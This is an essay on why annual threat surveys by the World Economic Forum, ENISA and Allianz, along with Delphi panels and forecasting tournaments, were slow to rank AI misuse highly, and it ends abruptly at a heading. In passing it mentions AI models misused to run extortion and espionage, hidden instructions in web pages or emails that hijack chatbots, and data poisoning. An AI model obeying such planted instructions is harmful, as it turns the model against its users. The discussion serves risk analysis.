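# Why annual threat surveys miss sudden advances in AI capability

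## How threat surveys, expert elicitation and horizon scanning work

An annual threat survey asks people who work in security, insurance, risk management or public policy which threats matter most. The organisers combine the answers into a ranking. Companies use the rankings when they set budgets, and governments when they set priorities. Panels of specialists, forecasting contests and organised searches for early signs of change serve a similar purpose.

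People disagree about whether these surveys missed the arrival of artificial intelligence as a threat. Respondents showed little worry about AI-assisted fraud, hacking or fake media before late 2022, and in January 2026 respondents to one of the best-known surveys still ranked harm from AI 30th of 33 risks over the next two years. Whether these results were a failure or a fair judgement depends on what the organisers asked, when they asked it, and what respondents could have known at the time.

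The AI in question is mostly generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, sound or computer code on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of examples. OpenAI, an American AI company, had offered programmers access to its text-writing model GPT-3 since 2020. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a free chat window through which anyone could use a newer model from the same family. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The release mainly widened access to the technology. A fraudster who wanted fluent emails in a foreign language no longer needed a programmer, or an accomplice who spoke the language.

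Arguments about AI threats often confuse what a system can do with what people do with it. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, misuse is deliberate use of the system to cause harm, and harm is the resulting loss or injury. A model that writes a persuasive fake invoice in a laboratory test has shown a capability. A criminal who sends the invoice to a thousand firms is misusing the model, and the harm starts when one of them pays. Sarma and colleagues separate the existence of a capability from its wide deployment and its measurable effects on society. They note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, but they warn against assuming that AI will be as slow, since software can spread almost at once. Because harm can lag behind capability, a survey respondent can be badly wrong about how fast capability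 advances and still be right about harm over the next two years.

### The annual survey

The most common instrument is the practitioner threat survey, a recurring questionnaire that asks people in security, risk or insurance about the threats they have met or expect to meet. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar survey with a wider range of respondents, drawn from a network of academics, executives, officials and people from international organisations and civil society. The Forum collected 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302 of them.

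The Forum drew up a list of 33 global risks and asked respondents to pick the one most likely to cause a material crisis worldwide in 2026. Respondents also scored the likely impact of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and could name any risk they thought the list lacked. The Forum then ranked the risks by average score.

The World Economic Forum's survey labels only the ends of its scale, low and high, so a 5 from a banker may not mean the same as a 5 from a climatologist. Respondents don't give probabilities. They rate "likely impact", which combines the chance of an event and its size in one number. The Forum keeps any response that has at least one substantive answer and took at least two minutes, although the severity question alone invites 66 scores. Still, the survey is a decent record of what a large and well-connected group was worried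 about in the late summer of 2025, and because the list of risks stays much the same from year to year, readers can track how those worries change. This helps a board or ministry check whether it has overlooked something its peers fear. For its national lists, the Forum uses a separate survey of more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies.

### The Delphi panel

When data are lacking, researchers can use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting judgements, often probabilities, from specialists. One long-established form is the Delphi method, which RAND researchers invented. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that its purpose is to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

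A Delphi survey runs in rounds. The experts fill in a questionnaire separately, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers without names, and each expert may then revise. Anonymity is meant to stop a famous professor from swaying the others. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers invited anyone whose estimate fell outside the middle half of the answers to justify or reconsider it. The final group answer is a statistic, such as a median, so the experts don't have to agree on a wording. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions usually converged, mostly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy rose with repetition in cases where it could be checked. Forecasts about a new technology can't be checked yet, and a panel may converge on a wrong figure.

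Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi survey on AI alone. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each AI risk within their own field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Each level came with examples, which for catastrophic included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. This method produces a mean severity score and a probability for each level of harm, which the Forum's scale cannot give.

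Policy teams use smaller panels. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for British officials, recommends 12 to 16 experts. Each expert names about ten emerging issues, picks the ten most important from the pooled list, then scores the leading issues out of ten. The officials get a ranked table of priorities. The handbook advises them not to ignore low-scoring issues, which may need more research or become controversial later.

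### The forecasting tournament

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on questions that have a date and a definite answer, and the organisers score the forecasts. An influential example is the contest that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA's programme page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, describes the aim as making intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely. Five research teams competed on hundreds of questions. One question, given in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

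The scoring rule was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. If the true chance is 20%, that forecast averages 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, while a confident 0% averages 0.20 and a cautious 50% averages 0.25.

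In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament. One of its methods was to have the top 2% of its forecasters each year work together. These superforecasters were generalists with a proven record, and they kept their lead the following year, which lucky guessers would not have done.

Forecasting tournaments can miss sudden threats because someone has to think of each question in advance. IARPA's questions were mostly due to resolve within a year, with a reasonable forecast between 10% and 90%, which makes sense for comparing teams but leaves out improbable shocks.

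The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and subject experts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and a longer report, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, compared the forecasts with the 38 outcomes known so far. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

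### The horizon scan

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later. British officials use it to look beyond the current parliament, according to the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*. In the Office's toolkit procedure, a small project team recruits about ten scanners with different backgrounds. They read academic papers, trade journals, foreign newspapers and social media for weak signals, which are early and often ambiguous hints of change. Each week for six weeks, every scanner writes a page about one development, explaining how it bears on the policy in question and why it might be important. A workshop then places the developments on a grid of likelihood against impact, and four to eight of them go into a report. The Office asks teams to include some that are improbable but would do great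 damage.

Horizon scans are written for policy teams. Britain's environment department, the subject of the case study *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025), has been building up its own scanning capability. The teams receive a list of signs with reasons attached, and any scores on the grid are rough aids to sorting. A scan can pick up something that no questionnaire lists. But it can hardly fail, because one or two pages out of sixty will look prophetic in five years whatever happens.

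### One threat, several answers

Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked the deliberate use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons third of 24 AI risks by severity, with a mean score of 3.49 out of 5, tied with the two risks above it. Of all the experts, 26.8% named it among their three main worries, more than any other risk. The experts who rated its severity gave it, on average, a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. A horizon scanner might instead have submitted a page about malicious software whose author seemed to have used a chatbot.

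In 2031, nobody will be able to check how good these answers were, because neither "third of 24" nor a mean of 3.49 can be compared with what happened. If AI-assisted attacks turn out to have done little damage, a defender of the ranking can correctly reply that it recorded what experts feared in 2025. Tetlock and colleagues make the same complaint about the phrase "might happen", which can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context. They add that forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed tend to say that the event almost happened or that it will happen yet, and a rank makes similar excuses possible.

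The 21% figure is easier to test, since researchers can look for the deaths or losses. It is still hard to test conclusively, because the definition of catastrophe also includes civilisation-scale damage to things like privacy and democratic norms, which people will argue about, and the figure applies only if no new safeguards are introduced. Saeri and colleagues present such percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

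A tournament organiser would make the question more precise by asking whether a single AI-assisted intrusion will cause losses above $1 billion by the end of 2027, according to a named insurer. A forecaster who answers 20% can be scored as soon as the insurer's figures are available. One outcome cannot prove a 20% forecast wrong, since events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. But after fifty such forecasts, a reader can check whether about ten of the events happened.

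### What counts as a miss

A survey missed an event if it meets all of these conditions:

- The survey closed before the event happened.
- Its question covered the event.
- Respondents gave the event little weight (a place near the bottom of a list, say, or a probability of a few per cent) although evidence for it was available when they answered.

Surveys often close well before their results are published. The Forum stopped taking answers on 22 September 2025 and published on 14 January 2026, so respondents would have had to predict an event in November 2025. If they overlooked something from July 2025, they were slow to notice it rather than poor at forecasting.

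Whether a survey covers an AI advance depends on whether its questions are about capability, misuse or harm. The Forum asks about impact on a global scale over two or ten years. An AI system's leap on a mathematics test falls outside that question, so a low rank for AI harm does not show that respondents failed to expect the leap. When no question covered an event, the gap is in the questionnaire and the respondents are not to blame. Under the condition about evidence, they are also not to blame for giving low weight to something that nobody had reason to expect at the time. A missed event need not be a discontinuous shift, meaning progress far ahead of the past trend, because people can also fail to expect steady progress.

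The conditions are strict because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more likely or more obvious than it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it with three experiments in a 1975 paper. According to PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary for patient safety workers, participants who learned an outcome tended to see it as relatively inevitable, an effect called "creeping determinism". In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early work, Fischhoff names as a strong influence Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which showed how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack.

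The strength of hindsight bias is uncertain. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants rated the actual outcome about 59% likely in hindsight, and about 49% likely when then asked to judge as if it had not yet happened. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replication studies, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 work, of which one succeeded and two failed. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning the result, the opposite of what the bias predicts. But their memory of their own earlier expectations shifted towards what had happened.

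Hindsight bias matters for surveys because it distorts memory. Someone who recalls in 2026 having seen ChatGPT coming may be sincere but mistaken, and warning people about the bias does little to correct it. It is safer to rely on dated documents that show the survey's closing date, question wording and published score, and on evidence that was in print before the survey closed.

The condition about evidence still allows some hindsight, because someone who already knows the outcome chooses which old paper counts as the warning. It helps to count how many equally strong warnings about other threats proved wrong. A better check is to find a forecast written in the same months, by someone with the same evidence, that gave the event substantial weight.

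## What the annual surveys said about AI, 2022 to 2026

Three organisations have ranked AI against other threats several times since 2022. The World Economic Forum runs a survey of global risks. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, asks security specialists which threats will matter by 2030. Allianz, a German insurer, asks companies, brokers and insurance staff which risks worry businesses most. Each ranked AI, or a category that included it, shortly before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and again in autumn 2023.

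### The World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) had no separate entry for AI. Its survey ran from 7 September to 5 October 2022, and the closest of its 32 risks was "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which ranked last over two years and 18th over ten. That entry also covered brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering, quantum computing and the metaverse. Misinformation and disinformation, which generative AI makes cheaper to produce, ranked 16th over two years. Respondents also ranked the worst current crises from a list of 14, none of which concerned AI or misinformation.

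Survey respondents expected new technology to cause more trouble later. BRINK reported in *Longer-Term Risks Dominated by Technological and Environmental Concerns* that the severity score for frontier technologies was 35.9% higher on the ten-year question than on the two-year question, the largest increase of any risk. We can't tell how much of that increase was fear of AI, because the same entry also covered technologies such as gene editing.

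A year later, the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) gave AI its own entry, which ranked 29th of 34 risks over two years and 6th over ten. The survey ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023. The frontier technologies entry, now without AI, came last again over two years and fell to 24th over ten. AI had probably accounted for much of the earlier long-term worry about frontier technologies, although ChatGPT had also been out for ten months by then. The World Economic Forum kept 1,490 of 1,852 responses, and 1,312 people scored at least one risk over two years. Nearly half of the sample worked in the private sector.

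Misinformation rose from 16th to first over the same twelve months. The Forum had also changed the list, adding seven risks and removing three about failures of governance. All three had ranked above misinformation, but removing them would have raised it only to 13th, so respondents must have become more worried about it relative to other risks. AI was at least part of the reason. When the Forum asked people to choose up to five likely crises for 2024, 53% chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", second only to extreme weather, at 66%. Someone who feared what chatbots and fake videos would do to elections could express that fear through the misinformation entry without giving the separate AI entry a high score.

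The two-year rank has barely moved since. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* surveyed more than 900 experts between 2 September and 18 October 2024, and AI slipped to 31st of 33 risks. The Forum noted that concern was low even though companies and individuals had spent the year experimenting with AI tools, and it warned against complacency. In the survey that closed on 22 September 2025, AI ranked 30th. A change of one or two places means little because the list of risks and the sample also change from year to year.

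AI's ten-year rank was 6th in the 2024 and 2025 editions and 5th in 2026, when it was 25 places above the two-year rank. Respondents also put AI 8th among the risks most likely to cause a crisis in 2026, a year that falls inside the two-year period. The results are compatible because only 4% of respondents, roughly fifty people, chose AI as their single top risk for 2026, too few to change an average of more than a thousand scores by much.

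The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for the 30th place. Respondents may see harm from AI as distant, or they may count it under established risks such as armed conflict or misinformation. Both have some support. About a third of respondents expected a calm or stable two years for technological risks, a better outlook than for geopolitical ones, which fits the first explanation. But they also ranked misinformation 2nd and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI could contribute to either. The ranking can't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters to anyone using it to set a budget.

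### ENISA

In November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, ENISA announced the ten cybersecurity threats its experts expected to emerge by 2030, following an eight-month exercise. AI abuse ranked tenth. Compromised software supply chains ranked first and advanced disinformation campaigns second.

ENISA revisited the list a year later. *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (Mattioli and Malatras, 2024) describes an online Delphi survey that ran from 25 September to 10 October 2023. ENISA invited 33 experts, and 24 logged in at least once. Of those, 13 logged in more than twice, completed the whole survey and left comments. Participants scored each threat for impact and likelihood, and ENISA multiplied the two scores to rank 21 threats.

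In 2023 AI abuse moved up one place, to ninth, as its score rose from 12 to 13.22. The score is likelihood multiplied by impact. Likelihood rose from 3 to 3.86, while impact fell from 4 to 3.43. (ENISA's comparison of the two years misprints the change in impact as a rise of 0.86, the same as for likelihood.) The experts had come to think AI abuse more likely and, if anything, less damaging. The 2022 scores are whole numbers, so rounding could account for most of the fall in impact, but not for the whole rise in likelihood. Even a 2022 likelihood of 3.49, which rounds to 3, would have had to rise by more than a third of a point.

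AI abuse rose in the ranking mainly because other threats' scores fell. Attacks on space infrastructure and attacks using data from smart devices both scored 16 in 2022, then dropped to 12.52 and 12.29, below AI abuse at 13.22. If the other nine threats had kept their 2022 scores, AI abuse would still have had the lowest score of the original ten.

ChatGPT probably raised the likelihood score for AI abuse. Mattioli and Malatras call the increase unsurprising given the wide coverage of new AI applications. One expert proposed adding excessive trust in algorithms as a threat, after a student believed a Google answer about EU fines over the expert's own. In its news release *Skills shortage and unpatched systems soar to high-ranking 2030 cyber threats*, ENISA calls the rise of AI abuse an expected outcome of the spread of AI models. It may have looked expected by 2024, but ENISA's 2022 list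 gave AI abuse the joint lowest likelihood of the ten threats.

The Delphi survey's separate entry for AI that disrupts or enhances cyberattacks ranked 16th of 21, with an impact of 3.07 and a likelihood of 3.19. It ranked below tampering with the software that checks for deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). The experts disagreed less about its likelihood than about that of most threats for which ENISA reports the spread. One participant objected that experts who start from known threats and rate how likely they are to grow will miss new kinds of threats. ENISA printed the objection among four suggested additions to its list.

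### Allianz

Allianz publishes its Risk Barometer each January, based on a survey conducted the previous October and November. According to Allianz (2026), AI ranked 11th in 2021, 12th in 2022, 14th in 2023, 12th in 2024, 10th in 2025 and 2nd in 2026. Its rise from 10th to 2nd was the biggest in the 2026 ranking. Of the 3,338 respondents that year, 32% named AI, and only cyber incidents ranked higher. AI came second in the Americas, in Asia Pacific and in Africa and the Middle East, and third in Europe. It was among the top three risks for large, mid-sized and small firms.

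Some of the eight-place jump may come from a change of label. Allianz presents the six ranks as one series, but earlier barometers appear to have listed AI as an example within a wider entry for new technologies. Companies already worried about AI may have found it easier to say so once an entry was named after it. The new label is unlikely to explain the whole jump, because AI adoption had also changed the risks companies faced.

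Respondents were mostly concerned about risks to their own companies. Allianz gives implementation challenges, liability and misinformation as examples in its AI entry. Respondents cited business interruptions from failed automated systems, penalties under new regulations, and reputational damage from biased decisions or leaked data. Allianz's chief economist, Ludovic Subran, said many companies were adopting AI faster than governance, regulation and staff could keep up. Even so, 44% of those who answered the AI questions thought AI brought their industry more benefits than risks, and 19% thought the reverse.

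In reports published the same month, Allianz ranked AI 2nd and the Forum ranked it 30th. These rankings can be consistent, because a company can reasonably expect trouble from its own AI systems next year while thinking that AI is unlikely to damage the world economy by 2028. Allianz also counts AI misinformation under AI, while the Forum lists misinformation separately, near the top.

### Rankings and events side by side

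OpenAI followed ChatGPT in March 2023 with GPT-4, a much stronger model. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. The next month Hong Kong police described a fraud in which a company employee paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download.

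Reports of AI doing much of the work in an attack came later. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing the model's hacking ability.

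| Survey | Closed | AI's rank | Main AI events in the next twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2023 edition | 5 October 2022 | Frontier technologies, including AI: 32nd of 32 over two years, 18th over ten | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| ENISA, 2022 list | By November 2022 | 10th | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| Allianz, 2023 edition | November 2022 | 14th | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| World Economic Forum, 2024 edition | 9 October 2023 | 29th of 34 over two years, 6th over ten | Fake Biden calls, Hong Kong fraud, o1 |
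| Mattioli and Malatras (ENISA update) | 10 October 2023 | AI abuse 9th of 21, AI-enhanced attacks 16th | Fake Biden calls, Hong Kong fraud, o1 |
| Allianz, 2024 edition | November 2023 | 12th | Fake Biden calls, Hong Kong fraud, o1 |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 edition | 18 October 2024 | 31st of 33 over two years, 6th over ten | R1, extortion of 17 organisations |
| Allianz, 2025 edition | November 2024 | 10th | R1, extortion of 17 organisations, espionage campaign |
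| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | 22 September 2025 | 30th of 33 over two years, 5th over ten | Espionage campaign, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Allianz, 2026 edition | November 2025 | 2nd | Claude Mythos Preview |

The Forum and Allianz both publish in January, so neither series yet includes answers from people who knew about Claude Mythos Preview.

### Did any edition miss something?

Every edition in the table covered threats and harm, not what AI systems would be able to do, so GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview can't count as misses for any of them, however much they surprised people. Whether an edition missed something depends on how large a harm it covered.

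The World Economic Forum counts something as a global risk only if it would hurt a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. Respondents in autumn 2022 had some evidence about AI, since programmers had been able to use GPT-3 for two years and the public had been using AI image generators since the summer, but they still put frontier technologies last. Their two-year period ended in October 2024, and the largest loss in the table up to then was $25 million at a single company, so the low rank was a fair answer to the question. By the end of the autumn 2023 survey's period, in October 2025, 17 organisations had been extorted, which was serious for the victims but far below the Forum's threshold.

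The autumn 2024 survey is harder to defend. It ranked AI 31st of 33, even though a year of heavy adoption had given respondents more evidence, and both of the attacks in which Claude did much of the work came in the two years that followed. That ranking would look like a miss if the Forum had asked whether criminals or spies would use AI to run intrusions. But it asked about harm on a global scale, and an espionage campaign against thirty targets falls well short of that. The autumn 2025 survey ranked AI 30th, and it is too early to judge that ranking because the two years it covers run until September 2027.

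These tests were easy to pass, because most global catastrophes don't happen in any given two years, so a low rank for almost any of them will usually look right afterwards. The respondents' change of mind about misinformation is better evidence that they were slow. They moved it from 16th to first within a year, and the new evidence was largely a technology that programmers already had. Still, their second answer came about three months before the fake Biden calls. They didn't miss the threat in 2024, since they had ranked misinformation first, but they may have overrated it.

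ENISA's 2022 list has the best claim to have anticipated events. Its experts ranked AI abuse in the top ten, while the Forum's respondents that year ranked frontier technologies last over two years. The comparison is a little unfair to the Forum, since ENISA looked as far ahead as 2030 and only at cybersecurity, and the Forum's respondents were far more worried about frontier technologies over ten years. Still, it shows that people with access to the same evidence could take AI misuse seriously before ChatGPT. The 2023 update mostly reflected developments that had already happened.

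ENISA's 2023 panel ranked AI-enhanced cyberattacks 16th, which is the closest thing to a miss in the table. The survey closed almost two years before Anthropic first reported an AI-run extortion campaign, and its question plainly covered attacks of that kind. The panelists were security specialists and ChatGPT was already ten months old, yet they ranked the threat below a shortage of staff and disruption from natural disasters. Still, they gave it a likelihood of 3.19, which is hardly a dismissal. If attacks become common but do little harm by 2030, which is still possible, rating the threat as fairly likely and not very damaging will not have been a mistake.

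Allianz's respondents were the slowest to react. They ranked AI 14th in the edition they completed just before ChatGPT appeared and 12th a year later, the same as in January 2022. It did not reach the top ten until January 2025. The slow climb is not a miss, because nothing in 2023 or 2024 shows that they underestimated the damage to businesses. One large fraud doesn't make AI a leading cause of loss. They raised AI to 2nd only when companies had begun to depend on it and had seen the problems for themselves. That was five months before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but respondents were thinking mainly of failed projects, lawsuits and misinformation, so they deserve little credit for foreseeing a model that is good at hacking.

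## First explanation: the questionnaires cannot register a sudden change

Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey kept AI near the bottom of the two-year ranking for three years while the technology changed a great deal. They may have seen no reason to move it, or some may have noticed the change but had nowhere on the questionnaire to record it. Some may also have recorded it in a way that was lost when the organisers combined the answers.

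In this explanation, the fault lies with the questionnaires, not the respondents. We can check parts of the argument because the Forum later changed its survey design and other researchers have asked similar questions in different ways.

### A fixed list of risks

In September 2022, the obvious place for a respondent to record a fear of AI was the entry on frontier technologies. The World Economic Forum defined this entry to cover AI and five other technologies, with a single score for all six. Suppose a respondent thought AI deserved a 6 and the other five technologies a 2 each. She could round the average to 3, or score the entry by its most dangerous technology and answer 6. The definition gave no guidance, so two people with the same opinion could give very different scores.

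Organisers deliberately keep such lists stable. The World Economic Forum says in its method notes that the basic concept behind each risk stays the same between editions, even when the wording changes. Without this consistency, nobody could track opinion over several years, as the Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) does. But it also means that new entries arrive late. In 2022 the Forum added the cost-of-living crisis and misinformation in response to trends it had already observed. AI got its own entry in autumn 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release.

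The new entry's high ten-year rank suggests that the shared entry had hidden long-term worry about AI. But AI still came near the bottom of the two-year ranking, even though respondents had by then seen what ChatGPT could do, so the shared entry probably wasn't hiding much near-term worry in 2022.

Surveys that ask about AI in detail get more alarmed answers. Before ChatGPT, Mirsky and colleagues listed 33 things an attacker could do with AI. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports that the 22 organisations they interviewed saw 24 of these as significant threats. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), experts from industry and academia named impersonation as the biggest threat, a judgement supported by the fake Biden phone calls and the Hong Kong video fraud of 2024. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that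 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a large security conference, expected attackers to use AI within twelve months.

Neither result proves that the Forum's list suppressed a warning. Respondents can easily call 24 AI techniques significant when they don't have to weigh them against a recession or a war. The Black Hat answer was years early if "use" means that AI did most of the work, since the first public reports of such attacks came in 2025. If "use" can mean anything at all, nobody can check whether the answer was right. Still, practitioners had opinions about AI misuse well before 2022 and gave them when asked directly.

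### Averages and the worried minority

The Forum ranks risks by their mean score, which can hide a small group of very worried people. If 10 of 100 respondents score a risk 7 and the other 90 score it 3, the mean is (10 × 7 + 90 × 3) / 100 = 3.4. The mean is also 3.4 if 60 people answer 3 and 40 answer 4, though nobody is alarmed. The median, or middle answer, is 3 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the worried group either. This matters for sudden changes because only a few people are likely to notice one early.

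The real scores for AI show a milder version of this. In the 2026 edition of the World Economic Forum report, the most common two-year score for AI was 3, and just over half of respondents gave it 3 or less. About 9% gave it 6 or 7, so up to a hundred of the roughly 1,100 people who answered the severity questions expected very serious harm by 2028. The mean was 3.50, and it would have been about 3.2 if those people had all answered 3 instead. Averaging did mute their warning, but most respondents did not share it. On the ten-year question, about half gave AI a 6 or 7 and the mean was 5.28, so the average does reflect alarm when many respondents share it.

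The World Economic Forum printed the full spread of scores in its chapter on AI, where a careful reader can find the worried minority. Its map of how risks trigger one another can hide such a minority because, according to the method notes, it leaves out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents identified. If a fifth of respondents connected AI with the failure of a power grid, for example, the map would not show the link.

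Organisers have a good reason to dampen extreme answers, as surveys of cybercrime losses show. These surveys collect victims' reported losses with no upper limit and scale them up to the whole population. Florêncio and Herley calculate in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that in a survey of 1,000 people standing for 200 million, one person who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the total. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission threw out two answers from an identity-theft survey of about 5,000 people because including them would have roughly tripled its estimate. On the Forum's seven-point scale, one person among 1,100 can move the mean by less than 0.01, which protects the ranking from false extreme answers but also limits the influence of well-informed minorities.

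### Choosing one risk or scoring them all

In the 2026 edition, AI ranked 8th for the current year and 30th over two years, but the two rankings came from different kinds of question. The Forum based the current-year ranking on how many people picked AI as the most likely crisis, and the two-year ranking on the average of everyone's scores.

Counting first choices favours risks that a few people feel strongly about, while averaging favours risks that nearly everyone finds fairly serious. Pollution shows the same effect in reverse. It ranked 24th as the most likely crisis of 2026, picked by only about 1% of respondents, but 9th over two years. Hardly anyone expects pollution to cause a sudden global emergency, but most people think it does a lot of harm.

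AI's 8th place is also uncertain because it rests on the choices of about fifty people. If half of them had picked something else, AI would have fallen to somewhere between 11th and 17th, where seven risks each drew about 2%. A ranking that so few people can change will reflect a new worry early, but it will also vary a lot by chance.

The format can't explain the whole gap, because the two questions also covered different periods and were worded differently. One asked what was most likely to cause a crisis, and the other asked about likely impact. The World Economic Forum's separate poll of business leaders keeps the two-year period but uses a format closer to picking. Between March and June 2025, the Forum gave respondents a list of 34 risks and asked for the five biggest threats to their own country. AI made the top five in 20 of 116 countries and came first in three. That suggests the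 format matters, although these were different people thinking about their own countries rather than the world. A clean test would ask the same people about the same two years in both formats.

A survey that lets respondents pick only one threat can also hide others that concern them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems, meaning software that learns from data. Each organisation could choose only one attack from a list of 11, and five attacks got no votes. One of the five used doctored physical objects, such as an altered road sign that a driverless car misreads. Kumar and colleagues say that this attack resonated with interviewees, but no organisation chose it, so someone who saw only the vote count would conclude that nobody cared about it.

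### Answers that stand for fifteen months

The Forum's 2022 survey closed on 5 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Forum published the results on 11 January 2023 and replaced them in January 2024, when the answers were fifteen months old. A company setting its 2024 budget in autumn 2023 would have read that frontier technologies ranked last of 32 risks over a two-year horizon.

The delay matters more when the subject changes quickly. It would hardly matter for a risk like soil erosion, but a capability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. Over fifteen months, a capability grows about 4.4-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 13.5-fold if it doubles every four.

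Faster publication would remove at most about three of the fifteen months, the time between the end of the survey and the release of the report. The rest of the delay comes from the annual cycle. Even if the Forum published on the day the survey closed, the answers would be a year old when the next ones replaced them, and by then the capability would have grown 3.3-fold or eightfold.

Delay excuses the people who rely on the ranking more than it excuses the ranking itself. The question covers two years, so a respondent who expected fast progress could have allowed for it. Harm also does not necessarily grow as fast as capability. And delay can't explain why AI ranked 31st in autumn 2024, when respondents had known about ChatGPT for almost two years.

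### Asking people what they have met

Practitioners tend to name threats they have met or heard about, and few have met a new one. In Kumar and colleagues' interviews, one security analyst was mainly worried about targeted fake emails and malicious software, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Another interviewee called them an "unknown unknown". Only 5 of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks. Many security analysts assumed that the standard software kits for building models were safe because large companies had released them.

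Even the threats that these organisations did fear were often ones they remembered. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, far more than chose any other attack. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the reason was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. One financial technology firm mentioned Tay when explaining its choice. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which starts from these interviews, cites further interviews that found low awareness among developers, who put making a product work ahead of securing it.

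A larger survey shows how a questionnaire can miss a new technology while it is spreading. Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues recruited 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They didn't share the questionnaire with people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, which was reasonable because they wanted people who built models or prepared the data. But in the first summer after ChatGPT's release, this left out people whose only contact with AI was through these new tools. The questionnaire covered the six attacks that academics had studied most. It did not cover hidden instructions in a web page or email that a chatbot reads, which soon became a standard way to attack chatbots.

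Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50 and spread widely, which is roughly what people might give if they had no idea. The researchers decided the answers were too uninformative to use. If practitioners can't say whether they would notice an attack, their reports of having seen none are weak evidence that none took place. Grosse and colleagues accept that their survey covers only the routes of attack practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be higher.

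Respondents who wanted to check their impressions against a register of past attacks would have found little useful information. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that the collection of AI security incidents still lacked practical standards.

Practitioners can still provide useful evidence. Most of Grosse and colleagues' questions were about how respondents had set up their systems, which people could answer without ever having suffered an attack. About 40% said that outsiders could send queries to their model. Almost half said they had adapted someone else's model, so a flaw planted in the original could reach them. These answers describe exposure to attack, and they would have been just as informative before any attack had occurred.

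### Whose attacks get reported

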